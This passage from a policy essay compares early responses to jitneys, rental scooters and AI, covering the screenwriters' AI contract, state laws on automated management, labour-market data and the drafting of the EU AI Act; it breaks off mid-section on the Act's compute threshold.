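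The usual estimate for the United States is 62,000 jitneys in mid-1915. Davis (1989) uses it in *Competition's Moment*, a history of jitneys in Canada, but notes that other historians put the number at 24,000 or below 10,000. *Jitney Operations in the United States*, by Saltzman and Solomon, explains that the figure of 24,000 comes from a trade magazine, which doubled its number of subscribers to account for drivers who did not subscribe. The method is crude, and the estimate is for 1916, when there were probably fewer jitneys. Whatever the national total, jitneys took up to half of the streetcars' rush-hour passengers on some routes in Detroit and other cities.

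Contemporaries disagreed about whether jitneys would last, and some were wrong in each direction. "Nothing can stop the jitney now, no corporation, no legislation," an enthusiast wrote in May 1915, quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Way Before Uber* (2022). In January, officials in Portland, Oregon, had declined to license jitneys because they expected them to lose money and disappear. Two months later they were drafting an ordinance with driver examinations and monthly brake inspections, according to the Morning Oregonian's *Jitney Inspection Is Decided Upon* (1915).

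### Franchises, taxes and bonds

Street railways usually held a franchise, a contract that let a company run streetcars on public streets, often as a monopoly, in return for payments and duties. In Atlanta, the streetcar company was the city's largest taxpayer, owed the city 2% of its gross income, and had to pay for street paving (Chambliss 2008, *A Question of Progress and Welfare*). In Baltimore, streetcar revenue helped fund the parks. A city that let jitneys ruin its street railway would have had to find this money elsewhere, because jitney drivers earned too little to replace it.

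The streetcar companies asked for rules on licences, routes, hours and insurance, and most cities adopted some version of them. In Atlanta, the streetcar company's president helped write the ordinance. Limits on routes and hours drove out people who gave a few rides on their way to work, but they didn't end the jitney trade. Davis argues that they even prolonged it in Canada, because passengers preferred jitneys that kept to a route and came regularly.

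Bond requirements did the most damage to the jitney trade. Cities required each driver to guarantee between $1,000 and $10,000 to pay the victims of accidents. In Canada, the bond usually cost $200 to $250 a year, payable in advance, while a driver who owned his car cleared no more than $2.00 to $2.50 a day. He therefore owed roughly a hundred days' earnings before he had carried anyone. Large Canadian insurers refused to cover jitneys at any price, and the small American firms that would cover them often failed, leaving drivers without a valid bond. Cities had a fair reason for the requirement, since a pedestrian hurt by a penniless driver could recover nothing. But they did not require insurance from other motorists, who could injure people just as badly.

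### Los Angeles, 1914 to 1917

In Los Angeles, retailers and the *Los Angeles Times* were demanding strict rules by January 1915. On 27 February the city council adopted an ordinance requiring a $5,000 bond, according to the news report *Los Angeles Passes Jitney Ordinance*. It also required a light inside each car and forbade drivers to stray more than three blocks from their advertised route. The mayor vetoed it for being too weak. A streetcar trade journal later complained that drivers had paid only $2.50 a month until 1 July, which suggests that a bond requirement took effect that day, exactly a year after Draper's first ride.

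The same journal reported 302 jitneys operating on 16 August 1915. Chesney, in *The Return of the Jitneys*, gives 1,000 for 1916, so either the trade recovered or the streetcar men missed many cars. Streetcar employees then collected signatures for a ballot measure that barred jitneys from congested districts and required every car to run daily from six in the morning until midnight, which an owner who drove alone could hardly do. Streetcar workers took supporters to the polls in 550 cars, and on 5 June 1917 voters approved the measure by 52,449 to 42,578. Chesney counts 32 jitneys left that year.

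Jitneys were widely used when they lost at the polls in 1917 with 45% of the vote. Payne estimated that they carried more than 60,000 people a day in Los Angeles in 1915, and PBS SoCal's *Free the Jitney! When Buses, Rail, Bikes and Feet Ain't Enough* cites a figure of 150,000. Their many satisfied passengers slowed their opponents but did not stop them.

Jitneys also declined for reasons other than regulation. Many drivers had ignored depreciation, so they had no money for another car when the first wore out. Fuel and parts became scarce as the United States entered the war. In Winnipeg, the number of cars working as taxis fell from 663 in 1915 to 450 in 1917, before the 1918 ban cut it to 172, according to Taxi Library's *Winnipeg Cab History / 52*. In Montreal, jitneys failed within three months without any rules against them, because so few drivers joined that passengers had to wait too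 long.

### Davis on the Canadian cities

Street railways in Canada succeeded against jitneys because other people also wanted the jitneys gone. Davis rejects the idea that the companies controlled the city councils, since they were so unpopular that most politicians could win more votes by attacking them. Streetcar workers feared for their jobs, and most of the labour movement supported them. Suburban homeowners had bought houses near a streetcar line and relied on a flat fare that short trips subsidised. Downtown merchants blamed jitneys for traffic that private cars were also causing. Newspapers carried alarming stories about young men and women sitting on each other's laps in jitneys.

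Davis gives lost tax revenue as the ultimate reason. Jitneys cut the street railways' income, which reduced what cities collected from the railways. Hundreds of drivers were also harder to supervise than one company. Cities therefore had a financial interest in the street railway monopoly, whether they favored private or public ownership.

Canadian cities imposed licences and bonds on jitneys within months, in 1915, but took longer to ban them. Vancouver and Winnipeg gave their street railways exclusive franchises in 1918. Ottawa followed in 1923, Hamilton in 1926 and London, Ontario, in 1929, while Toronto gave its transit commission a veto over new jitney licences in 1924. Some American cities were also slow. Kansas City's jitneys peaked in November 1919, with more than 450 drivers, according to the Jackson County Historical Society's *From Jitneys to Lyft*. Early rules weakened jitneys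 almost everywhere, and cities could then remove the survivors when they had something to gain. Winnipeg, for example, got a bus route from its street railway in return for the ban.

### Thousands of drivers and no Uber

Writers who compare jitneys with Uber usually point to money, and Gizmodo calls Uber's investors and lobbying the key difference. Some jitney drivers did organise, so the Saturday Evening Post overstates the contrast when it says that jitneys never had an organisation to fight city hall. Los Angeles drivers had an association of about 700 members, and every major Canadian centre had a drivers' association by August 1915. Atlanta's drivers sued the city, held rallies and kept going until the council banned them from most of the city in January 1925, ten years after they started.

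Jitney drivers' associations faced the kind of free-rider problem that Olson described. In Canada, members typically paid $2.50 a week, about one day's earnings, for scheduling, shared insurance and political defence. A driver who didn't join could work the same route, pick up the passengers whom the association had taught to wait there, and avoid the fee. Members therefore earned less than freelancers. No large investor had a reason to fund the political campaign either, because a jitney earned its owner a living and little more. Some car dealers helped, mainly to get rid of used cars, but most manufacturers disliked seeing their models wear out in public.

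Uber was a single company that took a share of every fare, so it could pay for the lobbying, lawsuits and fines itself. The Hamilton jitney drivers who defied their ban in 1928 had nobody to do that for them. Police fined them $45,000 over four months, at $20 a ticket, and the drivers stopped when they could no longer afford to take the case to another court. Jitneys were as popular as ride-hailing and spread as fast, which suggests that popularity and speed matter less than whether someone can turn them into political pressure.

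### Scooters in San Francisco

The scooter companies had investors, but they still lost their first dispute with regulators. Rental scooters appeared in Santa Monica, California, in September 2017. A rider unlocked one with a phone app and left it wherever the trip ended. In late March 2018 three companies, Bird, LimeBike (later Lime) and Spin, put scooters on San Francisco's pavements without asking the city. Bird's founder, Travis VanderZanden, had been an executive at Lyft and Uber, and the companies repeated Uber's approach of growing first and negotiating afterwards.

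The city attorney sent all three companies cease-and-desist letters on 16 April. The next day the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted unanimously to require a permit. City workers impounded more than 500 scooters over the following weeks, and residents filed nearly 1,900 complaints. The companies had to remove the remaining scooters by 4 June or pay $100 a day for each one.

Twelve companies then applied for permits. In August the city chose Scoot and Skip, neither of which had taken part in the spring launch, and allowed each to operate 625 scooters from 15 October. Lime argued in court that the selection had been unfair, but a judge refused to delay the scheme. A year later the city gave permits to Lime and Spin.

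### Had cities learned from Uber?

San Francisco's officials had watched Uber start in their own city, and their later statements suggest that they had tired of companies launching products before the city could review them. In 2019 the city created an office to review new devices before companies put them in public spaces. Norman Yee, the supervisor who proposed it, said that residents were not guinea pigs. Cities also shared advice through the National Association of City Transportation Officials, which published guidelines on scooters and rental bikes in July 2018, less than a year after Bird's launch. Los Angeles required scooter companies to provide detailed trip data as a condition of their permits. It could not require this of ride-hailing companies, which the state regulated.

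But a city could have acted quickly on scooters without learning anything from Uber. San Francisco had a closer precedent in rental bikes, and its scooter law extended the permit rule it had adopted for them. Early in 2017 a Chinese company, Bluegogo, planned to leave bikes around the city without permits, and the supervisors responded with a permit law within months. That December they also restricted delivery robots on pavements.

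Officials had been quick to object to Uber too, but in 2018 the city could enforce its order. An Uber car looked like any other car, and its driver owned it. A scooter stood unattended on city property with the company's name on it, so a worker with a van could take it away. San Francisco also had clear authority over its pavements, but not over ride-hailing.

The scooters had few committed users in San Francisco after three weeks, so they were not yet too popular to ban. In Santa Monica, scooters had been available for almost a year when a city panel ranked Bird and Lime below two rivals in August 2018. Bird and Lime switched off their scooters for a day and urged riders to protest at city hall, and the city ended up admitting all four companies. Santa Monica's officials had the same opportunity to learn from Uber as San Francisco's, but they faced many more regular riders.

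Policy learning probably made officials less patient and gave them model rules to copy. It probably did little more, since control of the pavement and the small number of riders would explain most of the result in San Francisco. A fairer test would compare cities that had fought Uber with cities that had not, all with similar powers and scooter use.

### Paris changes its mind

A city can also remove scooters after they have become familiar, as Paris did. They arrived in June 2018, and within about a year a dozen companies had put some 20,000 on the streets. In 2020 the city limited rentals to three companies with 5,000 scooters each. Complaints about accidents and parking continued, and on 2 April 2023 the city held a vote on whether to keep the scooters. The companies offered free rides to encourage their customers to vote, but about 89% of votes were against keeping the scooters, and they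 were gone by September.

Fewer than 8% of registered voters turned out, so roughly 90,000 people decided the question in a city of about two million. Many riders were young, and tourists could not vote. The result is better evidence of which side was more motivated to vote than of what most Parisians wanted. The mayor could act on it easily because the companies' contracts expired that August and the city only had to decline to renew them.

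| Case | Speed of spread | Opponents first organised | First binding rule | Use by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jitneys | About 30 to nearly 1,000 cars in autumn 1914 | Within months | Bond, apparently July 1915; near-ban, 1917 | At least 60,000 passengers a day | Streetcars won |
| Atlanta jitneys | Began in early 1915 | Within weeks | Ordinance of 1915, fought in court until 1919; ban, 1925 | Unknown | Streetcars won after ten years |
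| San Francisco scooters | Three companies launched within days | Within weeks | Permit law, April 2018 | Three weeks of service | City won; some companies returned under permit |
| Paris scooters | About 20,000 in a year | By 2019 | Limit of three companies, 2020 | 15,000 scooters by the time of the vote | Removed in 2023 |

In all these cases, the service needed streets or pavements that the city controlled, and the city could enforce its rules against individual cars or scooters. The opponents had less in common. Jitneys faced street railways, which were concentrated incumbents of the kind Comin and Hobijn had in mind. No comparable industry fought scooters in San Francisco, where most of the complaints came from pedestrians, a scattered group that Olson would have expected to stay quiet. They needed little organisation because the nuisance was easy to see and the city gave them an easy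 way to report it. This supports the prediction that a sudden shock can help people respond.

### Whether the quick rules were good ones

*The Jitneys* (Eckert and Hilton, 1972), the best-known criticism of the early rules, blamed the suppression of jitneys for much of what people found "most unsatisfactory" in city transport half a century later. Davis thinks this may be right but notes that the paper did not try to prove it systematically, and supplies part of the missing argument. Street railways said that jitneys stole their most profitable passengers at rush hour, but rush hour was expensive to serve. In December 1913 Vancouver's street railway needed 70% more cars at the peak than for its basic service, and the extra cars and crews had little to do for the rest of the day. Jitneys could have carried some of the rush-hour passengers. They were also the only form of public transport nearly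 as fast as a private car, so without them commuters who disliked crowded streetcars had more reason to buy a car.

Chesney is more sceptical. Hilton belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, a network of free-market thinkers, and Chesney argues that writers of this school took a simple lesson about deregulation from a complicated history. Jitneys served the profitable routes, and a city that relied on them might have lost its less profitable streetcar routes. Jitney drivers in Los Angeles also objected to a clause that would have made them carry passengers of any race, and Atlanta drivers promised not to serve Black passengers at all. Atlanta's Black newspaper, the *Independent*, sided with the streetcars, which were segregated but did carry Black passengers.

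Private cars would probably have taken many of the streetcars' passengers anyway. The number of cars registered in Atlanta's county rose from between 6,000 and 8,000 in 1915 to 20,000 in 1920, while jitneys were still running, and the 1925 jitney ban did not save the streetcars there. Eckert and Hilton's claim is plausible for the busiest routes of large cities but doubtful as an explanation of the general decline of public transport.

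The clearer fault in the jitney laws is how long they lasted. Cities could have kept the insurance and inspection requirements and tested whether jitneys helped at rush hour, but most chose rules meant to end the trade. Saltzman and Solomon found in 1973 that many of these rules were still in force, long after most of the streetcars they protected had gone. They warned that the rules could block dial-a-ride, a new shared minibus service booked by telephone. San Francisco's scooter permits were closer to what Collingridge recommended. They began as a trial with a fixed limit on the number of scooters, and the city changed both the limit and the companies after a year.

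## AI and jobs: how workers and legislatures have responded since 2022

Cities could stop jitneys and scooters because both operated on public streets. Firms can adopt AI through a software subscription, which in most workplaces requires no outside approval. In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, some American workers have won binding rules on AI, mostly through unions that were already decades old. Legislatures have passed laws on how employers may use software to select and supervise workers, but very few on whether employers may replace workers with it.

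### How far AI has spread

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion by September 2026. If everyone alive is a potential user, that implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.9 a year, close to the fastest rate in the national records that Greene and colleagues kept. Since October 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, the rate has slowed to about half of 0.9.

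Employers have moved more slowly. Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses. Since September 2023 it has asked whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, at first only to produce goods and services. The share reporting AI use rose from 3.7% to about 10% in two years, as Tabarrok reports in *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to any business function, and the new wording raised the share to about 17%. It had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the bureau's data.

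Use by individual workers comes from a separate survey in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Implied growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly users worldwide | 100 million, November 2023 | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | 0.9 |
| American workers using generative AI for work | 33%, August 2024 | 41%, November 2025 | 0.3 |
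| American firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7%, September 2023 | About 10%, late 2025 | 0.5 |
| American firms using AI in any function | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 0.5 |

Other counts are much higher. Large firms adopt AI first, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it by October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the start of 2026 employed 32% of workers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI at more than half, but its data come from Ramp, a payment card company whose customers are not representative of American firms.

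### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions will take decades to absorb AI, however quickly the models improve. One reason is that a model can do well on exam questions and still do real work poorly. Where errors are costly, as in medicine, organisations adopt a tool only after long trials. The largest gains also come only when an organisation reorganises around the technology. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and productivity rose only decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and jobs around many small motors.

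AI models have become much better since October 2025 at work that resembles a real job. That month, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing. The projects had taken professionals almost 30 hours each on average. Human judges decide whether a client would find the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

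The share of firms using AI rose by less than half over most of the same period, and its growth rate did not visibly change, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. But the Census figures end a month before the best model came out, so they cannot show how employers will respond to it. If employers were mainly waiting for better tools, the growth rate should rise well above 0.5 during 2027.

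Most use is also light. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

At a rate of 0.5, the share of American firms using AI would take about four and a half years to go from 25% to 75%. That would be long enough for a legislature to fail once and try again. But workers could lose out sooner, because an employer can stop replacing people who leave without reorganising anything.

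### Jobs that nobody was hired for

American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. It is now 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. These figures come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining. The researchers attribute the shortfall to firms hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while elsewhere it hardly changed.

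RAISE US has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the group has more than $500 million to spend, largely on education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. RAISE US acknowledges in its report that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and that September fewer than 4% of firms were using AI to produce anything, so something other than AI probably started the decline.

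*You’re (not) Hired* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, offers better evidence because it uses employers' administrative records and compares industries by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. Monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the fall, and some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

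Hiring began to fall almost at once, when very few firms had bought AI software, which is odd if the software was doing the work. Employers may have left posts empty because they expected AI to fill them. Or the industries exposed to AI may have been hiring fewer beginners for unrelated reasons, such as the spread of remote work.

In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These results don't contradict the hiring study, because the most exposed industries are a minority and a manager who leaves a post unfilled may not think of it as a cut caused by AI. New York State has also had trouble measuring AI's effect by asking employers. Since March 2025, the form employers there use to announce mass layoffs has included a box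 for automation. Bloomberg reported that about 160 companies had filed notices over most of the following year and that none had ticked the box.

### Why these workers are hard to organise

If a trade hires 5% fewer beginners because of AI, nobody can tell who would otherwise have been hired. The people who miss out have no employer to strike against and usually no union. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, and the share is especially low in finance.

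AI affects translators, programmers, paralegals and call-centre staff at once. They have different employers and professional bodies, unlike taxi drivers, who did the same job in the same city under the same regulator. A rule that protected translators would not protect programmers, so each group has to pay for its own campaign.

Many of the workers whose jobs are at risk from AI also use it, since two in five American workers use generative AI in their jobs. A programmer, for example, may fear being replaced by an AI tool and still object to losing access to it. In the ride-hailing dispute, by contrast, the taxi drivers and the passengers were mostly different people.

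Workers may also underestimate their own risk. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment at theirs by 0.5%. Yet *It's Time to Build the Breakwater* (Kinder, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade. These surveys asked different people different questions, so they are only loosely comparable, but many people seem to expect AI to cost other people their jobs, which gives them little reason to join a campaign.

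### The screenwriters' contract

Hollywood's screenwriters were much better placed to bargain over AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) bargains for most American film and television writers, and the studios negotiate with it through a single body. The guild's contract expired on 1 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The guild proposed banning the use of AI to write or rewrite scripts, the use of its output as source material, and the training of AI on members' work. According to the guild's record of the talks, WGA (2023), the studios rejected all three proposals and offered annual meetings about technology. AI was one item in a larger dispute, and the two sides were about $343 million a year apart.

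The writers went on strike on 2 May and could return to work on 27 September, a date given by the law firm DLA Piper (2023). After 148 days they had won most of what they had asked for on AI. The guild lists the terms in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*:

- Nothing written by AI counts as literary material, so software cannot be a writer under the contract.
- A writer who receives a new AI-generated script to work on is treated as its first writer, and the studio can't pay only the lower fee for a rewrite.
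- A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.
- Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to.
- The guild keeps the right to argue that training AI on members' scripts breaks the contract or the law.

The rule on first writers discourages the use of AI drafts without banning them. A studio may generate as many as it likes, but it saves little because it must still pay a person the full price of a script. The writers won no restriction on using their work to train AI, only the right to keep contesting it.

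The next contract kept the 2023 terms and added little. The two sides reached a deal in April 2026 after about three weeks of talks, according to Fortune (2026), and about 90% of the members who voted approved it. If a studio licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, it must now notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, according to the WGA summary of the deal. The studios did not agree to pay, as Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) points out. The contract also keeps the minimum staffing rules for writers' rooms that the guild won in 2023, which the studios had wanted to relax.

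The guild put most of its effort into its health fund, which gained at least $321 million over four years. The fund was short of money partly because the studios were making fewer shows and employing fewer writers. The guild's AI terms can stop a studio from paying a writer less for reworking an AI-generated draft, but they don't require the studio to commission more work.

Actors reached a deal without a strike. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 more than 90% of those voting approved a contract that union leaders say protects actors from synthetic performers, although only about 19% of eligible members took part. Video-game performers struck for nearly eleven months, from July 2024, to win rules on digital copies of their voices and movements. Las Vegas hotel and casino workers' 2023 contracts promised $2,000 in severance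 for each year worked if technology eliminated a job.

### What parliaments have proposed

Parliaments have hardly discussed paying people who lose their jobs to technology. In a study of 33 parliaments, Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to classify what speakers wanted to do in 5,317 speeches on AI and work. The model's classifications largely agreed with those of human coders, who checked 728 speeches.

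| Response | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling and investing | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure, a national AI strategy |
| Regulating and restricting | 21.8% | A say for workers, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, lessons in using AI |
| Compensating | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

The study does not count proposals to slow AI down separately. It includes them under regulation and restriction, where the largest topic, at 36.1%, is copyright and the protection of creative work and media. Safeguards against job displacement make up 27.2% of that category, or about 6% of all responses, and proposals to slow adoption can be only part of this share. Because only about 0.6% of all speeches in early 2026 concerned AI and work, proposals to slow AI for the sake of workers probably appeared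 in no more than three or four speeches in ten thousand.

Most of the resistance came from the radical left. Roughly nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Social democrats, the traditional allies of trade unions, saw threat and opportunity about equally and leaned towards encouraging adoption. Radical-right parties tend to do well among workers whose jobs machines could take over, yet they talked about AI much as conservatives did. Parties in government were somewhat more favourable to AI than parties in opposition.

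Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare because the people who lose from AI have not yet formed a recognisable group. This fits the hiring data, in which the losers are hard to identify. But their data end in April 2026, before the American midterm elections that November, in which AI was a campaign issue.

### Why American unions do not lead the opposition

Many American union members benefit from AI, which gives their unions less reason to lead a campaign against it. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how the boom has affected electricians, plumbers and carpenters. Spending on building data centres, which house the computers that run AI, reached $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all the growth in non-residential construction that month. A local electricians' union in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of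 apprentices. In March the federation of building unions announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers.

These unions have lobbied against moratoria on data centres. The leaders of the wider labour movement have been reluctant to contradict them, although about seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre near them. The American Federation of Teachers runs a training programme with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its president does not support a national moratorium. Many workers also have savings tied to the stock market, which AI companies have helped to push up.

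Other unions disagree publicly about data centres. In August 2026 an official of the Virginia electricians' union argued in the *New York Times* that people should support them. The president of an office workers' union, whose members are more exposed to AI, replied in the *Guardian* that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible.

Olson's argument about small groups helps explain which side prevails. A data centre gives several hundred electricians steady, well-paid work in one place, and they know what they would lose under a moratorium. The office workers whom AI may replace are spread across the country, and most do not belong to unions. Unions do fight where AI would replace their own members, as the Teamsters have over driverless vehicles.

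### State laws on automated management

Unions have agreed more about software that manages people, since an electrician gains little if an algorithm can dismiss a warehouse worker. In 2025 California's union federation sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers before using software to make decisions about their jobs, and barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. The legislature passed it over opposition from business groups, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, saying that its notice requirements were too broad and would cover harmless tools.

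Illinois passed a narrower law in August 2024 that took effect in January 2026. Employers there may not use AI that discriminates against protected groups in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and must tell people when they use AI for such decisions. Colorado adopted a wider law on high-risk AI, including AI used in hiring, in May 2024, but postponed it before any employer had to comply. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, saying it would hold back job creation.

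New York City's experience shows how little such a rule can achieve. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish audits for race and sex bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Because the law gives employers much discretion to decide whether their tool counts, a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, and applicants can't tell whether the law protects them.

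None of these laws prevents an employer from replacing workers. Illinois passed a rare law that does protect human work. In August 2025 it banned AI from providing therapy, allowing it only in supporting tasks such as administration. The state's association of social workers backed the ban. Legislators cited patient safety, and there had been alarming reports about chatbots, but the ban also keeps a competitor out of a licensed profession. The profession could build on existing licensing law, as optometrists and wine wholesalers did in the 1990s.

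### A conference changes its rules

Professions can also make rules without a legislature, sometimes within months. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. No author may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and list their authors, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

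The committee could act quickly because it controls the only way into the conference and has to issue new instructions every year. It also didn't need to know how many jobs AI would eliminate, since its problem was too many papers. Even with the rules, STOC listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous meetings, though there might have been more without the limit. The organisers can drop or tighten the rules next year, which is much easier than amending a statute.

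### Speed, organisation and uncertainty

The speed of AI's spread explains little of how workers and legislatures have responded so far. AI has spread among American firms about as fast as internet use spread in the late 1990s, and legislatures have had four years to respond. The screenwriters won their rules on AI less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when the public was adopting it fastest.

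| Group | First organised over AI | First binding rule | AI use by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers | By spring 2023, through an old union | Contract, September 2023 | 3.7% of US firms | Won most terms, but not on training |
| Workers managed by software, California | By 2025, through the union federation | None from the bill vetoed in October 2025 | About 10% of US firms | Lost |
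| Applicants and workers, Illinois | Unclear | Law in force from January 2026 | About 18% of US firms | Protected from biased software, not from replacement |
| Young applicants for office jobs | Not organised | None | About 25% of US firms by October 2026 | Fewer openings |
| Theoretical computer scientists | 2026 | Submission rules for the 2027 conference | Unknown | Limited submissions, allowed AI |

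Uncertainty about the harm explains more, especially in legislatures. Forecasts differ enormously, even within one company. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, in In These Times, summarises three scenarios published by Anthropic. In the mildest, AI does about as much for growth as the internet did, while in the most extreme, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030. Politicians who don't know which to expect can support training and investment at little risk, and most have done roughly that.

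But screenwriters faced the same uncertainty in 2023. They had almost no evidence that AI was taking their work, and they went on strike partly over what it might do later. They were able to strike because they had a union, one set of employers to bargain with and a contract with an expiry date. Organisation therefore seems to be the best explanation of why some workers got rules on AI and others didn't. But it works only when members have the same interest, which is why a labour movement with millions of members has been less effective against AI than one screenwriters' union.

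Speed could matter more from now on. The writers' new contract runs until May 2030, a year longer than usual, and the guild cannot strike over new AI terms again until it expires. The best AI score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in only thirteen months.

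## The European Union's AI Act: a law overtaken while it was being written

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release and before most workers or companies had any reason to ask for rules on AI. The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, unlike the Platform Work Directive, which each country had to put into its own law. Even so, more than five years passed before the Commission could enforce the rules for the most capable models. By then those models could do things the Act's drafters had not planned for, and the EU had just postponed another large part of the law.

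The table shows the main steps alongside the state of AI at the time. The ChatGPT user numbers are OpenAI's own. The shares of firms come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which surveys businesses with at least ten staff.

| Date | Step | What leading models could do | How widely people used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often made things up | About 8% of EU firms used AI of any kind |
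| December 2022 | Member states agree their position | ChatGPT answered questions and wrote simple code | ChatGPT had a million users after five days |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam | 100 million weekly ChatGPT users; 8% of EU firms |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Models fixed about a third of the bugs in a standard software test | 200 million weekly users; 13.5% of EU firms |
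| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Models fixed about three-quarters of those bugs | 700 million weekly users; 20% of EU firms |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins | A model had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network alone | About 1.2 billion weekly users a month later |

The share of European firms using AI barely changed between 2021 and 2023. Its later rise to 20% implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.5 a year, the same as among American firms. Legislators therefore agreed on the Act when few European firms used AI, but a year after the public had started using it.

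### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The first draft sorted AI by what people would use it for. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, come with detailed duties. Limited-risk uses mostly require telling people that they are dealing with AI. Everything else is largely free of new rules. The draft did not mention models that have no single use, such as one that can sort job applications, write poems and help a hacker.

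The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, asked the EU to close this gap in August 2021. Member states first considered leaving general-purpose systems out, then changed their minds in 2022. They adopted their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. That position would have extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to settle the details later. The subject was already on the agenda, but ChatGPT made it the most contested part of the law.

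Developers wanted the duties to fall on companies that used a model for risky purposes. OpenAI told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to a paper that *Time* magazine later published. Google and Microsoft made similar arguments. In April 2023 more than fifty AI researchers and policy experts replied that many flaws arise in training, where only the developer can fix them. The European Parliament sided with them that June, by 499 votes to 28, and added duties for the developers of large models. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Heineken, then warned that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness.

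In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy almost stopped the new rules. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France hoped to protect Mistral, a seven-month-old start-up in Paris that had hired a former digital minister as an adviser, and Germany had a smaller developer, Aleph Alpha. The long procedure had given campaigners time to find a gap in the draft, but it also allowed Mistral, founded two years after the proposal, to win powerful allies before the law was finished.

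After three days of talks, negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Only developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", face stricter safety duties. France and Germany got their code, but developers who break the underlying law can be fined.

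### The compute threshold and the code of practice

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates this number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

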